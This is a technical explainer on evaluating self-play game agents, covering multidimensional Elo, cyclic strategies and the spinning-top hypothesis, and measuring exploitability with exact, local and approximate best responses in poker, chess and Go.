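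The vector encodes an agent's style, meaning which opponents it does unexpectedly well against. If we draw (x, y) as an arrow from the origin, the added term is the signed area of the parallelogram spanned by two agents' arrows. It is zero when the arrows lie along the same line and positive when w's arrow lies anticlockwise from v's. If three arrows of length 1.593 are set 120 degrees apart, each pair spans an area of 1.593² × sin 120° = 2.197, so the arrows reproduce the rock-paper-scissors table exactly with all three ratings at 0. In Run A, the rating would stay constant while the arrow kept rotating.

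Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on published results for eight Go programs: seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. They fitted ratings to all eight and then looked closely at three that form a cycle. One was a version of AlphaGo that used only its value network, which estimates who is winning from a given position. Another used only its policy network, which proposes moves. The third was Zen. The figures are the chances that the first-named program wins:

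| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | mElo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network version against policy-network version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Value-network version against Zen | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Policy-network version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The value-network version of AlphaGo usually beat the policy-network version, which always beat Zen, but Zen usually beat the value-network version. Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings, while mElo predicts all three correctly. Across all eight programs, using mElo instead of Elo reduced the distance between predicted and actual win rates from 0.85 to 0.35.

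This shows that cycles occur among serious Go programs and that a two-entry vector can represent one. It is weaker evidence that mElo predicts new games better, because the comparison appears to use the same win rates the ratings were fitted to. With three numbers per program, mElo has 24 numbers to match 28 pairings, so a closer fit was almost guaranteed.

### When mElo's numbers are not unique

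Elo ratings are unique, apart from an added constant, on any connected match schedule. mElo needs more than a connected schedule. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes whether mElo's vectors are unique from whether its predicted win probabilities are.

The games never determine the mElo vectors uniquely. Rotating every vector by the same angle leaves all the areas between them unchanged, and so does stretching the plane in one direction while shrinking it equally in another. Two fits to the same games from different random starting points will therefore usually give different vectors, and both may be right. Unlike an Elo rating, which has a meaning within its pool, a single mElo vector means almost nothing, so evaluators should compare predicted win probabilities instead.

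If too few pairs have played, the data may also not determine the predicted probabilities uniquely. For simplicity, the preprint drops the separate rating and gives each player only a vector. Suppose that, among four players, A never meets D and B never meets C. The four vectors contain eight numbers, and the area-preserving transformations account for three of them, which leaves five to determine from four known win rates. Many values for the chance that A beats D are therefore consistent with the data. Under Elo, three pairings that link all four players would be enough to determine every probability.

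The preprint gives a sufficient condition for unique predictions with two-entry vectors. The check starts with three players who have all won and lost against each other, then adds the others one at a time. Each win or loss pushes a new player's vector, which has a finite best value only if the pushes come from all sides. In one of the preprint's examples, a newcomer who has beaten all three players has no finite best vector, but has one after an additional loss. Nobody has shown whether a data set can fail this check and still have unique predictions.

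The preprint also describes a fault in how mElo updates its vectors after each game. The step size depends on the length of the opponent's vector, so vectors can grow without limit or shrink towards zero. In one simulation, two players start with short perpendicular vectors, the learning rate is 0.9, and one player wins 60% of the games. While the vectors are short, a win for that player multiplies their length by about 1.45 and a loss multiplies it by 0.55. The geometric average per game is 1.45^0.6 × 0.55^0.4, or about 0.984, so the vectors shrink towards zero and mElo ends up predicting an even match. Dividing each step by the combined length of the two vectors removes the problem.

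How often this happens in practice is less clear. A learning rate of 0.9 is several times larger than the usual Elo step, which is about 0.18 in log-odds when K is 32. By the same calculation, at a rate of 0.2 the vectors shrink only when the stronger player wins less than about 52.5% of the time, and predicting an even match is then a small error. The preprint's simulations have only two or three players.

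### The case for plain Elo

Elo can predict results reasonably well even when its assumptions are wrong. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested both the assumptions and the predictions on eight collections of real results: Renju (a five-in-a-row board game), chess, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Go, the card game Hearthstone, and Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two language models' answers. The largest collection, from an online Go server, has 12.9 million games among 426,105 players, and the one with the fewest competitors has 27 Hearthstone deck types.

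They first tested whether a fixed rating per player could have generated the results. They split each collection in half at random, fitted ratings to each half separately, and checked whether adding the first half's ratings as an extra input improved the fit on the second half. If Elo's model were correct, the second half's ratings would already contain everything useful, so the first half's could help only by chance. For Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena, they used a different extra input that picks up cyclic patterns. They rejected Elo's model on all eight collections, with p-values ranging from 0.001 to below 10⁻¹⁰. A second version of the test, which allows for matchmaking that depends on earlier results, rejected the model on every collection at one step size, but did not reject it for Renju or StarCraft at a smaller step size.

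These rejections don't show that the games contain cycles. Players improve over time, which breaks the assumption of a fixed rating, and even a transitive game can have log-odds that aren't additive. With millions of games, the test can also detect departures from the model that are too small to matter.

Tang and colleagues then measured how well each system predicted the next game from the previous ones. The figures below are average log losses, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.693.

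| Data | Games per player | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6109 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6387 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6372 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 |

Elo beat mElo on five of the eight collections, while mElo was ahead on Go, Hearthstone and, barely, chess. TrueSkill predicted best on chess and Go. Like Elo, it gives each player one strength, but it also tracks how uncertain that strength is. These results support the claim that one strength per player predicts well in practice, but they don't always support the same claim about Elo's particular formula.

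They explain this by splitting the total loss into two parts. The first is the loss the model would have had with the best fixed settings in hindsight, which is lower for more flexible models. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from learning those settings one game at a time. Elo has one number per player to learn, and because its loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), a standard theorem limits the regret per game to a constant times the square root of the ratio of players to games. The limit holds even if players change or the model is wrong. mElo has more numbers to learn, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because its loss function isn't convex.

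To check the explanation, Tang and colleagues simulated transitive games whose log-odds aren't additive, using 100,000 games per simulation. With 1,000 players, or about 200 games each, Elo predicted better than mElo. With 100 players, the more flexible systems could overtake Elo. In the real data, when players had fewer than roughly 2,000 games each, mElo's errors while learning typically outweighed the benefit of its flexibility. mElo predicted better on results derived from the StarCraft agents in AlphaStar's training, which had about 17,700 games per agent. Chatbot Arena has even more games per player, but mElo gained nothing there because the best possible fits of the two models were nearly the same.

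Unlike the system that Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, the mElo in this comparison has no separate rating, so its vectors, with eight entries per player, must learn ordinary differences in skill as well as cycles. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* suggests that incorrect use of mElo is largely responsible for its poor results in comparisons like this one. This is a hypothesis, since the preprint doesn't rerun the comparison with its corrected updates.

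The defence of Elo is weaker for self-play agents than for human players. Elo has an advantage when each player has few games and when players change, but frozen checkpoints don't change. If ten checkpoints play 1,024 games per pair, as Jones's Hex agents did, each plays 9,216 games. With that many games, an evaluator can read the win rates directly from the table and has little need for a model to estimate them.

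A rating system that predicts results well can still rank players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues constructed a transitive example with five players and an uneven match schedule in which Elo ranks the second-best player below the third-best. After 10,000 simulated games, the confidence intervals for these two players were far apart and in the wrong order. More games on the same schedule would narrow the intervals without correcting the order.

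### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) hypothesized in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy playing have many cycles among strategies of middling skill and few among the weakest and strongest. If strategies are arranged by skill, with the strongest at the top, and the width at each level shows how many cycles there are, the result is shaped like a spinning top.

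"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues that people keep playing a game if practice makes them better at it, so the game needs a strong transitive part. It also needs different styles that counter each other, which create cycles. As players get stronger, skill matters more and style less, so the cycles shrink. Cycles are also small among the weakest strategies, which try to lose, because there are few ways to lose to everybody.

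To measure this, Czarnecki and colleagues use a procedure called Nash clustering:

1. Play every strategy in the pool against every other and record the payoffs.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a strategy from the pool. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly.
3. Put every strategy that has a positive probability in the equilibrium into the first cluster.
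4. Remove those strategies and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the rest until none are left.

A cluster's position in the sequence indicates skill, and its size indicates how much its members counter each other. For example, suppose the agents are a champion that beats everyone, a beginner that loses to everyone, and rock, paper and scissors in between. The first equilibrium is the champion alone, the second mixes rock, paper and scissors equally, and the last is the beginner. The clusters have sizes 1, 3 and 1, so the sequence is widest in the middle, like a spinning top. The ten checkpoints of Run B would form ten clusters of one, and all the checkpoints of Run A would fall into a single cluster.

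Earlier clusters are better than later ones only as groups. If two players each choose the best mixture of strategies from their own cluster, the player with the earlier cluster at least breaks even, but an individual strategy from a later cluster can still beat one from an earlier cluster.

### Why Go contains enormous cycles

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that some games contain extremely long cycles. Their proof uses the fact that two players can exchange messages through their early moves and then agree on who wins.

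1. Give every strategy an identification number.
2. Divide the 19×19 Go board in half, with 180 points for each player and the centre left empty. Each player fills its own half, and no stones can be captured while they do so.
3. The order in which a player fills its points encodes its number. There are 180! possible orders, enough for more than 1,000 bits, or 2^1000 different numbers.
4. Each player reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves and looks up the pairing in a fixed table of winners. The player that the table lists as the loser resigns.

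A game that allows 1,000 bits of communication can realise any table of wins and losses among 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. In one such table, every strategy beats all those with lower numbers, except that the first beats the last, so all the strategies form a single cycle. By the same reasoning, tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits of communication, enough to realise any table for 47 strategies. Ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota or Quake allow at least 36,000 bits.

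The proof is sound, but no sensible player would use these strategies, since they resign games based only on a number. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the wide middle of the spinning top and say that people are unlikely to play them. The theorem therefore shows that Go is not transitive over all possible strategies, but it doesn't show whether training will run into a cycle.

### Nine games and the size of the training population

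To study more ordinary strategies, Czarnecki and colleagues measured nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on both 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For every game except StarCraft, they built players from standard search programs. They varied how far each program looked ahead, used 50 random seeds for each setting and included programs that tried to lose. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 strategies per game. For StarCraft, they used the results of about 900 agents from AlphaStar's training.

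All nine games had the expected shape, with the largest clusters at intermediate skill. Even in 3×3 Go, the strongest strategies were in clusters with more than one member. Several artificial games didn't have this shape. In Blotto, where players divide a set of units between several battlefields, the clusters kept growing with skill, because a player who never varies the allocation is easy to exploit. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards, showed a similar pattern.

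The size of the clusters affects how many opponents a self-play agent needs. If the training population contains a whole cluster and a new agent beats every member of it, the new agent must belong to an earlier, stronger cluster, because the beaten cluster's equilibrium mixture at least breaks even against every strategy in that cluster or a later one. If the population lacks one of the cluster's styles, this isn't guaranteed, because the new agent might win by countering only the styles that are there.

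Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by simulating training on their tables of results. They started with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every game that they expected to be a spinning top. Above a critical size, which varied by game, training reached the best strategy in almost all experiments. A population of one, which corresponds to naive self-play, was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population size helped in a purely cyclic game.

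The researchers suggest this could explain why different successful programs needed such different training methods. A system that starts with strong search or has learned from human games begins high on the spinning top, where there are fewer styles to cover. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes the hypothesis holds for full-size games, and no one can calculate the required population size without searching the whole game.

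A sample made up mostly of middling strategies could also produce the spinning-top shape by itself. This follows from a random model that Czarnecki and colleagues offer as a model of real games. Each strategy's strength is drawn from a bell curve, and each pairing has some additional random noise. The model produces a spinning top because most strategies have middling strength, so more of them can form cycles there. In a related experiment, adding random noise to a purely transitive game made the clusters much larger. An evaluator who plays too few games per pairing could therefore mistake noise for cycles.

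### Chess and Xiangqi players

The original measurements came from programs, so other researchers checked the hypothesis against human games. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang used records from two online servers, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021). They describe the data as over one billion games, but they sampled only 120,000 Lichess games per month, or 1.44 million per year.

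"Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess" sorted players into rating bands and treated each band as a strategy. The payoff between two bands was the average result of their games with each colour. The study then ran Nash clustering and counted the rock-paper-scissors triples through each band. Cluster size and the number of triples both peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 in every year of Lichess data from 2013 to 2020, and in the 2019 data from FICS. Simulated training on these payoff tables converged when the population had at least 50 members, about the size of the largest clusters.

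Most players' ratings also lie between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck there because they face so many counter-strategies, and they recommend studying a wider range of openings. The data can't support that conclusion, because ratings would cluster in the middle even in a purely transitive game.

The method also makes it hard to tell whether these are real cycles of style. Each rating band averages over thousands of players with different openings and habits, so most differences in style should cancel out. Neighbouring bands therefore score almost evenly against each other, and a small error can change which one appears to be ahead. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicts. These entries are transitive by construction and are probably most common at the extremes, where there are few players,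 so part of the narrowing at the top and bottom could come from the method.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) made similar measurements for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in *JiangJun*. They analysed more than 10,000 human games from an online platform and again found a spinning top, with non-transitivity concentrated at middling ratings. This is a small sample for detecting non-transitivity. Even 20 rating bands would give 190 pairings with an average of about 53 games each, and a nearly even score over 53 games is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

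Their evidence from training is more relevant to self-play. They played checkpoints from a self-play run against each other and found cycles among them. They then built JiangJun, a program that trains against a mixture of earlier versions, and it won more than 85% of its games against a standard AlphaZero-style program for Xiangqi. We would expect this result if cycles had held the standard program back, but a single comparison between two complete systems can't isolate the cause.

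### What the samples leave out

Tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 strategies that behave differently, and Czarnecki and colleagues examined around 1,000 strategies per game. No sample could cover such a space, and the missing strategies might change the results. The search programs in their sample differ mainly in how far they look ahead and in their random choices, so they leave out most of what people mean by style. Human games have different gaps. Sanjaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which the chess program Stockfish, limited to the strength of weaker players, imitated their moves poorly, so results from programs may not apply to people, and results from people may not apply to programs.

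If three agents beat each other in a cycle over enough games, the game has that cycle, and adding more agents to the pool can't remove it. If a pool has no cycles, the game may still have cycles that involve agents outside the pool. This is a particular concern when the pool consists of checkpoints from one training run.

Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape they found in AlphaStar's training describes the agents it produced, and not necessarily StarCraft itself. The earliest agents look as though they were trying to lose, because every later agent was trained to beat them and they were never trained against the later ones. Cycles began to appear when the training added "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others.

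## Exploitability: how much a best response wins

A pool of opponents always leaves some strategies out, so an evaluator can instead look for the opponent that does best against the agent. That opponent plays a best response, the strategy that scores highest against a given fixed strategy. Exploitability is the best response's average payoff minus the value of the game, which is the average payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. In a symmetric zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0, so exploitability is the best response's average payoff.

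The earlier agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper against it wins an average of 0.25 per game, always playing rock earns 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.25.

A player who mixes these responses earns a weighted average of the three numbers, so the most any strategy can win is 0.25 per game, which is the agent's exploitability.

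A rating could miss this weakness. In a round robin against one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player, the agent ties with rock, loses 0.25 per game to paper and wins 0.25 from scissors. Its average score is 0, the same as the even mixture's, so Elo would give the two the same rating. But the agent's exploitability is 0.25, while the even mixture's is 0.

### NashConv and the general formula

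Many games favour one seat, so the general definition covers both. Let u(π, σ) be player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses strategy π and player 2 uses strategy σ, and let v* be the value of the game to player 1. For a pair of strategies π1 and π2, define

d1 = v* − (the minimum over σ of u(π1, σ))
d2 = (the maximum over σ of u(σ, π2)) − v*

Here d1 is how far player 1 falls below the value against a best response, and d2 is the same shortfall for player 2. *Depth-Limited Solving*, a poker paper whose full title is *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), uses d1 alone as the exploitability of a single strategy. For a pair, the standard formulas are

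NashConv = d1 + d2 = (the maximum over σ of u(σ, π2)) − (the minimum over σ of u(π1, σ))
exploitability = NashConv / 2

The value v* cancels, so it does not need to be computed. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) points out that finding the value is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy. Finding a best response is easier because one side of the game stays fixed.

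NashConv can't be negative, because each player could always keep its current strategy:

(the maximum over σ of u(σ, π2)) ≥ u(π1, π2) ≥ (the minimum over σ of u(π1, σ)).

Exploitability is zero only if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses this fact to search for equilibria by reducing an estimate of exploitability.

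Not all papers define exploitability the same way. Timbers and colleagues halve the sum, but Martin and Sandholm use the whole sum, so their figure for the same agent would be twice as large.

Averaging over the two seats also corrects for games that favor one seat. In dark Hex on a 3×3 board, where players can't see each other's stones, the first player can win every game. A perfect agent therefore loses to a best response whenever it plays second, but it wins whenever it plays first, so its exploitability is still 0.

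### Exploitability in Run A and Run B

In Run A, every checkpoint plays pure rock, pure paper or pure scissors. The best response is the style that counters it, which wins 90% of games and loses 10%, for an average payoff of 0.8. Exploitability therefore stays at 0.8 throughout the run, even when Elo ratings computed from games between consecutive checkpoints rise by 382 points at every step.

In Run B, the best response to every checkpoint is the tenth checkpoint, the strongest agent in the game. A checkpoint n steps behind the tenth has odds of 9^n to 1 against it, so its exploitability is (9^n − 1)/(9^n + 1).

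| Checkpoint | Exploitability, Run A | Exploitability, Run B | Best response's lead in Elo points, Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.999999995 | 3,435 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.99997 | 1,908 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.997 | 1,145 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.976 | 763 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 382 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Run B improves by the same amount at every step, but its exploitability barely changes until the last few checkpoints. The first seven all lose almost every game to the tenth, and a few hundred games against each would not be enough to tell their exploitabilities apart. Converting the best response's win rate into log-odds or Elo points shows the steady progress, but estimating a win rate that close to 100% takes a very large number of games.

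The ninth checkpoint of Run B has the same exploitability as every checkpoint of Run A, so a single measurement can't distinguish an agent that is one step from perfect play from one that is cycling. A player who picked one of three successive Run A checkpoints at random before each game would be playing the even mixture, which has an exploitability of 0.

### Computing a best response exactly

If the game is small enough, a program can find the best response by going through the whole game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves and chance events:

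1. Fix the agent's strategy. Its moves now have known probabilities, like the fall of the cards, so only the responder has decisions to make.
2. For each position, calculate the probability that chance and the agent's own choices lead there.
3. Group the positions that the responder can't tell apart, such as those that differ only in the agent's hidden cards. Each group is an information state.
4. Work backwards from the end of the game. In each information state, average the payoff of every action over the positions in the group, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the best action.
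5. The average payoff at the start is what the best response wins. Repeat for the other seat.

Kuhn poker is small enough to work out one step of a best response by hand. Each player puts in one chip and receives one of three cards (jack, queen or king), and there is at most one bet of one chip. Suppose the responder holds the queen and the agent, acting first, has bet. If the agent always bets with the jack and the king, it is equally likely to hold either one. Calling then wins or loses 2 chips with equal chances, for an average of 0, while folding loses 1 chip, so the responder should call.

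An equilibrium player bets the jack only a third as often as the king. A call then wins a quarter of the time and averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1, the same as a fold, so the responder gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

The method's cost grows with the size of the game:

| Game | Approximate size | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 information states | Trivial |
| Leduc poker (six cards, two betting rounds) | 936 information states | 30 microseconds |
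| 3×3 abrupt dark Hex | 27 million information states | 47 seconds |
| Heads-up limit Texas hold'em | 10^14 decision points | Barely feasible |
| Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em | 10^160 decision points | Infeasible |
| Go | 10^170 decision points | Infeasible |

Heads-up poker has two players, and in limit poker the rules fix the size of each bet. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) made it possible to compute a best response in heads-up limit hold'em, using a method that often avoids visiting the full game tree and runs well on many processors at once. In no-limit poker, players can bet any number of their chips, which makes the game too large for this computation.

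### Exact comparisons of self-play algorithms

Until recently, most researchers who trained agents for games with hidden information reported exact exploitability only for very small games, or relied on head-to-head matches. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) argues that both practices are unsatisfactory. A small game like Leduc tests whether an agent can learn precise probabilities for a few situations that it meets repeatedly, whereas a large game requires good play in situations it has never seen. Head-to-head results are hard to interpret when strategies beat each other in cycles, and research groups don't use the same opponents.

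They therefore wrote exact best-response programs for five larger games, each with about 6 to 27 million information states. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Their code stores a strategy as the probabilities of a player's own move sequences, which takes roughly a thousandth of the space the full tree needs. It finds a best response in 11 to 47 seconds on a 24-core processor. OpenSpiel, the standard research library, ran out of memory on all five games.

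Rudolph and colleagues used these programs to compare seven training algorithms. Three are general-purpose policy gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD), which make successful actions more likely while limiting the size of each change and rewarding some randomness. NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER adapt methods from game theory that have guarantees of reaching an equilibrium, and R-NaD comes from a program for the board game Stratego. The experiment had two stages:

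1. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, training for 10 million steps.
2. They reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs from the first stage would not count.

The comparison took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 processor hours. The three general-purpose methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases, PSRO did well only sporadically in one game, and ESCHER was never competitive. Head-to-head results showed a similar pattern.

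These findings are surprising because plain self-play can cycle when information is hidden, and many researchers had dismissed general-purpose methods for that reason. Training settings may explain much of the discrepancy. The policy gradient methods did best with a randomness bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, but the default in seven popular software libraries is between 0 and 0.01. An agent that keeps some randomness in its play is less likely to end up always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

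The policies were still some way from equilibrium. In a check of their MMD code, Rudolph and colleagues measured an exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. Solvers that store a separate strategy for every information state reached an exploitability below 0.001 in both games.

The researchers warn against treating the question as settled. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one version of each rival method, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. They published every run because they had expected the rival methods to lose and had tuned those methods themselves.

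Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, use exact exploitability to compare ways of storing what an agent has learned. They replaced the neural networks in an equilibrium-finding algorithm with gradient-boosted trees, which make predictions by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. The trees reached lower exploitability than the networks in every hidden-information game tested. The researchers calculated exploitability exactly at each checkpoint in four of those games, but these four have at most 512 information states per player. Rudolph and colleagues consider this kind of benchmark unrepresentative, so the exact results are weak evidence about large games.

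### Local best response in poker

For no-limit hold'em, Lisy and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed an opponent that looks only one action ahead. They call it local best response, or LBR. It needs access to the agent's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand. LBR plays ordinary hands of poker against the agent as follows:

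1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of private cards that the agent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the agent's actions, multiply the probability of every pair by the probability that the agent would have acted that way with it, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
3. On LBR's turn, calculate its chance w of winning if nobody bets again, averaging over all the community cards still to come.
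4. Value a call at w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling.
5. For each possible bet, calculate the probability f that the agent folds, and LBR's chance w′ of winning against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + bet) − (1 − w′) × (cost of calling + bet)].
6. Take the most valuable action, or fold if none is worth more than 0.

Suppose the pot holds 4 chips, local best response (LBR) has no bet to call, and it has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 chips. If a bet of 4 chips makes the agent fold half its hands and LBR would beat 30% of the rest, the bet is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 4) = 1.8 chips. LBR therefore bets, even though it would usually lose if the agent called.

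LBR plays by the rules of poker, so on average it can't win more than the true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on how much an opponent can win from the agent.

Lisy and Bowling tested local best response (LBR) on a player that always calls, because they could work out the true best response to it. With stacks of 200 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), the best response is to wait for all the cards and bet everything when ahead, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won 34 when it could bet at any time, because it bet everything too early. When it could bet only in the last two rounds, it won 49. LBR did better with fewer options, so the lower bound it gives on exploitability depends on how well its search suits the agent being tested.

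They then tested programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. In matches between that year's top three, the margins were less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. LBR won several big blinds per hand from the programs it tested. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75, so each program's worst case was worse than always folding. The programs had learned from a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands as identical and restricts the choice of bet sizes. The grouping of hands accounted for more of the exploitability than the restriction on bet sizes.

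Exploitability measures only how an agent does against its worst-case opponent, which it may be unlikely to meet. In practice, a poker player who always folds is worse than the competition programs. It loses to anyone who bets, while the programs are hard to beat for opponents who don't know their weaknesses.

### Training an opponent to exploit the agent

LBR relies on rules of thumb specific to poker. A more general method is to train an opponent against the agent. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker research, includes a simple version of this method. A new agent trains against the frozen one, and its winnings after training are used to estimate the frozen agent's exploitability.

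Timbers and colleagues add a tree search. They call the method approximate best response, or ABR. It chooses each move like this:

1. Start from the current information state, where the opponent doesn't know the agent's hidden cards.
2. Sample a possible set of hidden cards, using the exact probabilities implied by the agent's strategy and its actions so far.
3. Simulate play from that position. The search chooses the opponent's moves, and the agent's fixed strategy supplies the replies.
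4. Stop at the end of the game, or at a new position where a neural network estimates the result.
5. Use the result to update the average payoff of the moves along the way, and return to step 2. The poker experiments used 800 simulations per move.
6. Choose a move according to how often the simulations tried each one.

The network trains on the results of these games and on the search's choices, as in AlphaZero. The opponent never looks at the agent's actual cards. If it did, it could win more than any legal strategy, and its winnings would no longer be a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

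Step 2 limits which games the method works for. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the program must list every hidden possibility and calculate the probability of each one under the agent's strategy. This is manageable in hold'em, where a player's private cards can be any of 1,326 pairs, but not in a game like Stratego, where the opponent hides the arrangement of a whole army.

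Timbers and colleagues first tested ABR in games small enough to check its results. One agent they attacked was trained for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on default settings. The figures below are NashConv values, which add up the winnings from both seats.

| Game | Agent | Exact NashConv | NashConv found by ABR | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random play | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
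| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | Random play | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |

By this measure, the trained agents were slightly worse than random play in both games. A head-to-head match revealed much less of this weakness. In Leduc, the A2C agent lost only 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium strategy, about 30% of the 2.39 that a best response would have won.

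In *Student of Games* (2021), the best A2C agent from a search over settings reached an exploitability of 0.078 big blinds per hand in Leduc. That is far lower than the untuned agent's, even after allowing for the difference in units, so the earlier poor result doesn't show that the algorithm itself is weak. Rudolph and colleagues later also found that settings matter a great deal.

Timbers and colleagues also compared ABR with LBR in heads-up hold'em, using three simple strategies with known NashConv. The figures are in big blinds per game:

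| Strategy | Exact NashConv | Found by ABR | Found by LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random play | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

LBR assumes that the agent will call until the end of the hand, so it does very well against a player that always calls. It does worse against random play, where looking several moves ahead helps. Both methods give lower bounds on exploitability, so an evaluator who runs both can keep the larger result.

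It is somewhat unclear which game these numbers describe, because the paper's text describes no-limit hold'em with four kinds of action but the table's caption says limit hold'em. With 200-blind stacks, Lisy and Bowling's figure for the player that always calls would give a no-limit NashConv of about 100, not 2.33. The numbers probably come from the limit game, or from a game with far smaller stacks, so they are weak evidence about full no-limit poker.

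### Attacking chess and Go agents

For larger games, Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero-style agents from scratch. In chess, ABR beat the agent saved after 50,000 training updates but failed against every version from 100,000 updates onwards. Those later versions were probably still exploitable, because the agent was weak against the chess program Stockfish. Without search, the network couldn't beat Stockfish at its lowest level, and with search it could beat level 5 but nothing stronger.

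The researchers suspect that the attack failed because ABR had no learning signal. It began with a random network, never won a game, and so never learned what winning required. They suggest starting it from a network trained on the agent's own self-play.

In Go, the agent won all its games against the programs Pachi and GNU Go, even without search. ABR still learned to beat it almost every time, no matter how many simulations the agent used per move. ABR took longer to find the weakness when the agent used more simulations.

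The AlphaZero-style agent's weakness was in how the game ends. ABR kept playing until the board was nearly full, and then both players passed. Human players would have removed the dead stones, which cannot avoid capture, and awarded the game to the AlphaZero-style agent. The computer's scoring rules left those stones on the board, so ABR won. The agent's network predicted a certain win until the end.

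Timbers and colleagues guess that the network had seen such positions only early in self-play and had since forgotten that they were losing. The network also gave passing such a low probability that the agent's search hardly examined it. In one case, with enough simulations, the agent's search lowered its estimate of the position to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent still passed. Passing was a real mistake under the agent's training rules, and the search for a best response exposed it. But the mistake is weak evidence about the agent's skill at the parts of Go that interest human players. Later attacks on KataGo, a much stronger program, led to a similar dispute.

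Approximate best response (ABR) takes a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments used 64 of Google's specialised processors to play games and 4 to train the network for a day. In Leduc, ABR takes 150 seconds, about 5 million times longer than the 30 microseconds an exact calculation takes. Timbers and colleagues recommend ABR only where exact calculation is infeasible.

### Comparing checkpoints with a lower bound

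A trained opponent that beats the agent reveals a weakness, which anyone can confirm by playing more games. If the opponent loses, we learn only that this search, with this amount of training, found no weakness, and the chess experiment shows that this may be weak evidence that none exists.

A falling exploitability curve is ambiguous when the figures come from learned opponents. The curve can fall because the agent improved or because later checkpoints faced weaker attackers. An evaluator comparing checkpoints should therefore give each attack the same network size and the same number of training games, simulations per move and random restarts.

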